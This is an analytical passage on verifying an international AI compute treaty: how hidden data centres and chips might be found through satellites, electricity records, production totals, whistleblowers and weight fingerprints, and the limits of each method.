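A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A one-megawatt data centre has chillers that look like those on many other buildings. A 0.1-megawatt one fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

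Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. Their main evidence is a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four failures are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

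False alarms are another difficulty when the search covers a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of five million buildings would produce 5,000 false leads.

The limit applies to power, so a host that switched from H100s to B200s could do about 60% more computing without becoming easier to find.

A host could hide a 10-megawatt hall inside a big factory, where a cooling tower would not look unusual, since 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres already have one. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

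How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's compute threshold. A single site just too small for satellites to find would need more than six years to break a ban at 10²⁷ operations, but only a few days to break the ban at 10²⁴ proposed by Scher and colleagues. Developers are also learning to train one model across distant sites, so a host could divide a large cluster among several ordinary-looking buildings.

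### Electricity, vibration and network traffic

Electricity companies can see a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre looks to an electricity company like a medium-sized business with a lot of refrigeration, and the United States has millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

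Inspectors can narrow the list of possible sites by comparing electricity records with satellite images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws as much power as a paper mill is worth a visit. However, the electricity company has to cooperate, and it may not if the government is cheating. A host can also avoid the records by generating its own power.

Network traffic is less useful. The chips in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data, but inside the building, and the host can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Sensors in the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even from an underground hall, but someone has to place them near the site, so inspectors can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

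### What production totals can establish

Instead of looking for buildings, an inspectorate can start from the number of chips that exist:

chips made − chips verified − chips verifiably destroyed = chips that could be hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten try a version of this with Epoch AI's figures. Of the 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

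Chips whose owner is unknown are not necessarily at a hidden site. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the "Other" category covers everyone outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. It includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed AI projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories. One of these owners, the cloud company CoreWeave, is publicly known to have 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

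A known owner also doesn't imply a known location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, but it doesn't show which countries their chips are in. A front company with a genuine purchase record can still look like a known owner after sending its servers abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power there. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of them. The figure of one million is too low for a treaty's purposes because a government could also take chips from well-documented owners. The inspectorate should subtract only the chips it has verified, not every chip with a known owner.

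The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI infers it largely from chip makers' revenue, which the makers record when they deliver to the first customer, often a server builder. The total excludes chips the makers haven't sold. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the world total.

Even a 1% error in a total of 20.2 million chips is 202,000, about ten times as many as the example site holds. To show that nobody had hidden sixteen chips, the inspectorate would need records accurate to better than one chip in a million. Production totals can help rule out a very large secret cluster, but not a small one. A million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, so they would probably be spread over many sites.

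### Why older chips are harder to account for

Makers sold most existing chips before anyone planned a treaty registry. The chips may have passed through several resellers, and owners may have scrapped some without keeping a record. Epoch AI is particularly unsure how many Nvidia chips most of the large cloud companies bought before 2024. A host that wanted a secret stockpile could claim that it had thrown away a few thousand A100s years ago, and inspectors would have little evidence to confirm or refute the claim.

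New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few factories make them. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today. If no new chips went missing, inspectors would have to search for hidden hardware only once, when the treaty took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten note that thieves could still take small numbers of chips in transit, and sixteen would be few enough to take this way.

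A hidden stockpile that can't grow will wear out, but it may not become less dangerous. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. After three years, 1,000 hidden H100s could do what once took 8,000. If the treaty's limit fell to match, inspectors would need to find smaller sites.

### Tips, whistleblowers and intelligence

In Iraq, insiders revealed what routine inspections had missed. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they could operate from the first day of a treaty. But their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

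Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 64% in the first year and 95% over three years. If five people know, it is only about 10% a year. Small sites, which are the hardest to find by satellite, are therefore also the hardest to find through informants. A government can also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so each person's chance of reporting may be far below 2%.

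Reports about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek illustrate how vague a tip can be. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers installed Blackwell chips in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, waited until the hardware passed inspection, then dismantled it and sent it to China. The original report cited six sources and gave the number of chips as "several thousand". The six may all have heard the story from one person. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* carries Nvidia's response.

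A senior American official later told Reuters that the chips were believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The region is larger than France and Germany combined, so inspectors would need the name of a building, or at least a serial number or delivery date that they could trace to one.

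A treaty should have the inspectorate check each tip against satellite images, electricity records and trade data before it requests a visit. Suppose the inspectorate receives 100 tips a year and five are true. If the check passes 80% of true tips and 10% of false ones, about four true tips and nine or ten false ones will lead to visits. Those 13 or 14 visits would use most of a quota of eighteen, and the check would miss one hidden site.

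Intelligence agencies can watch a suspected site without the host government's permission, but they are reluctant to reveal their sources and methods. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find such evidence hard to verify. A rival could also invent a tip to get its inspectors into a military base. In 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of the suspected North Korean waste sites, which let other governments judge part of the evidence for themselves. Without a right to challenge inspections, inspectors might be unable to follow up even a convincing tip about an undeclared building.

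### What a published model may reveal about its chips

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed to have found evidence of restricted chips in AI models that anyone can download. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Earlier models from the same four companies match the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

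The method works because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually start as pseudo-random values. A program generates them from a number called a seed, and the chip divides the work among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of values on a chip with a different number of cores. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 cores for Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. Training leaves a few of the starting values almost unchanged, so DePue could search for the seed and core count that reproduce them.

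Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes a search of about 6 trillion combinations for traces of NVIDIA Blackwell chips in six AI models. With that many attempts, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the mean. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For one DeepSeek model, the article reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

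Independent confirmation is limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he doesn't name them. He has published his code, but Soha reports that in mid-November the public files lacked data for two of the six models and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately supports the premise. It shows that a model's random starting values give it biases that persist through training, although its method identifies the seed but not the chip.

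Even if the claim is right, the pattern identifies only the chip that created the model's starting values, and the developer could have trained the model on different chips. The pattern also doesn't show where the chip was. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had both acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand (Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Either would explain the pattern in Moonshot's models, and renting chips abroad was apparently legal.

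Treaty inspectors could cite such a match when questioning an operator. An operator that had declared only H100s and then released a model with a 148-core pattern would have to say whose chips it had used. The method cannot be used on models that stay secret, and a developer who knows about it can evade it by generating the starting values on a declared chip.

DePue estimates that each training run, if done on Blackwell chips, probably took between 500 and 3,000 of them for two to three months. At the B200's rated power, plus a fifth for cooling and other losses, 3,000 chips would draw about 6.4 megawatts, less than any facility that Clymer's program found.
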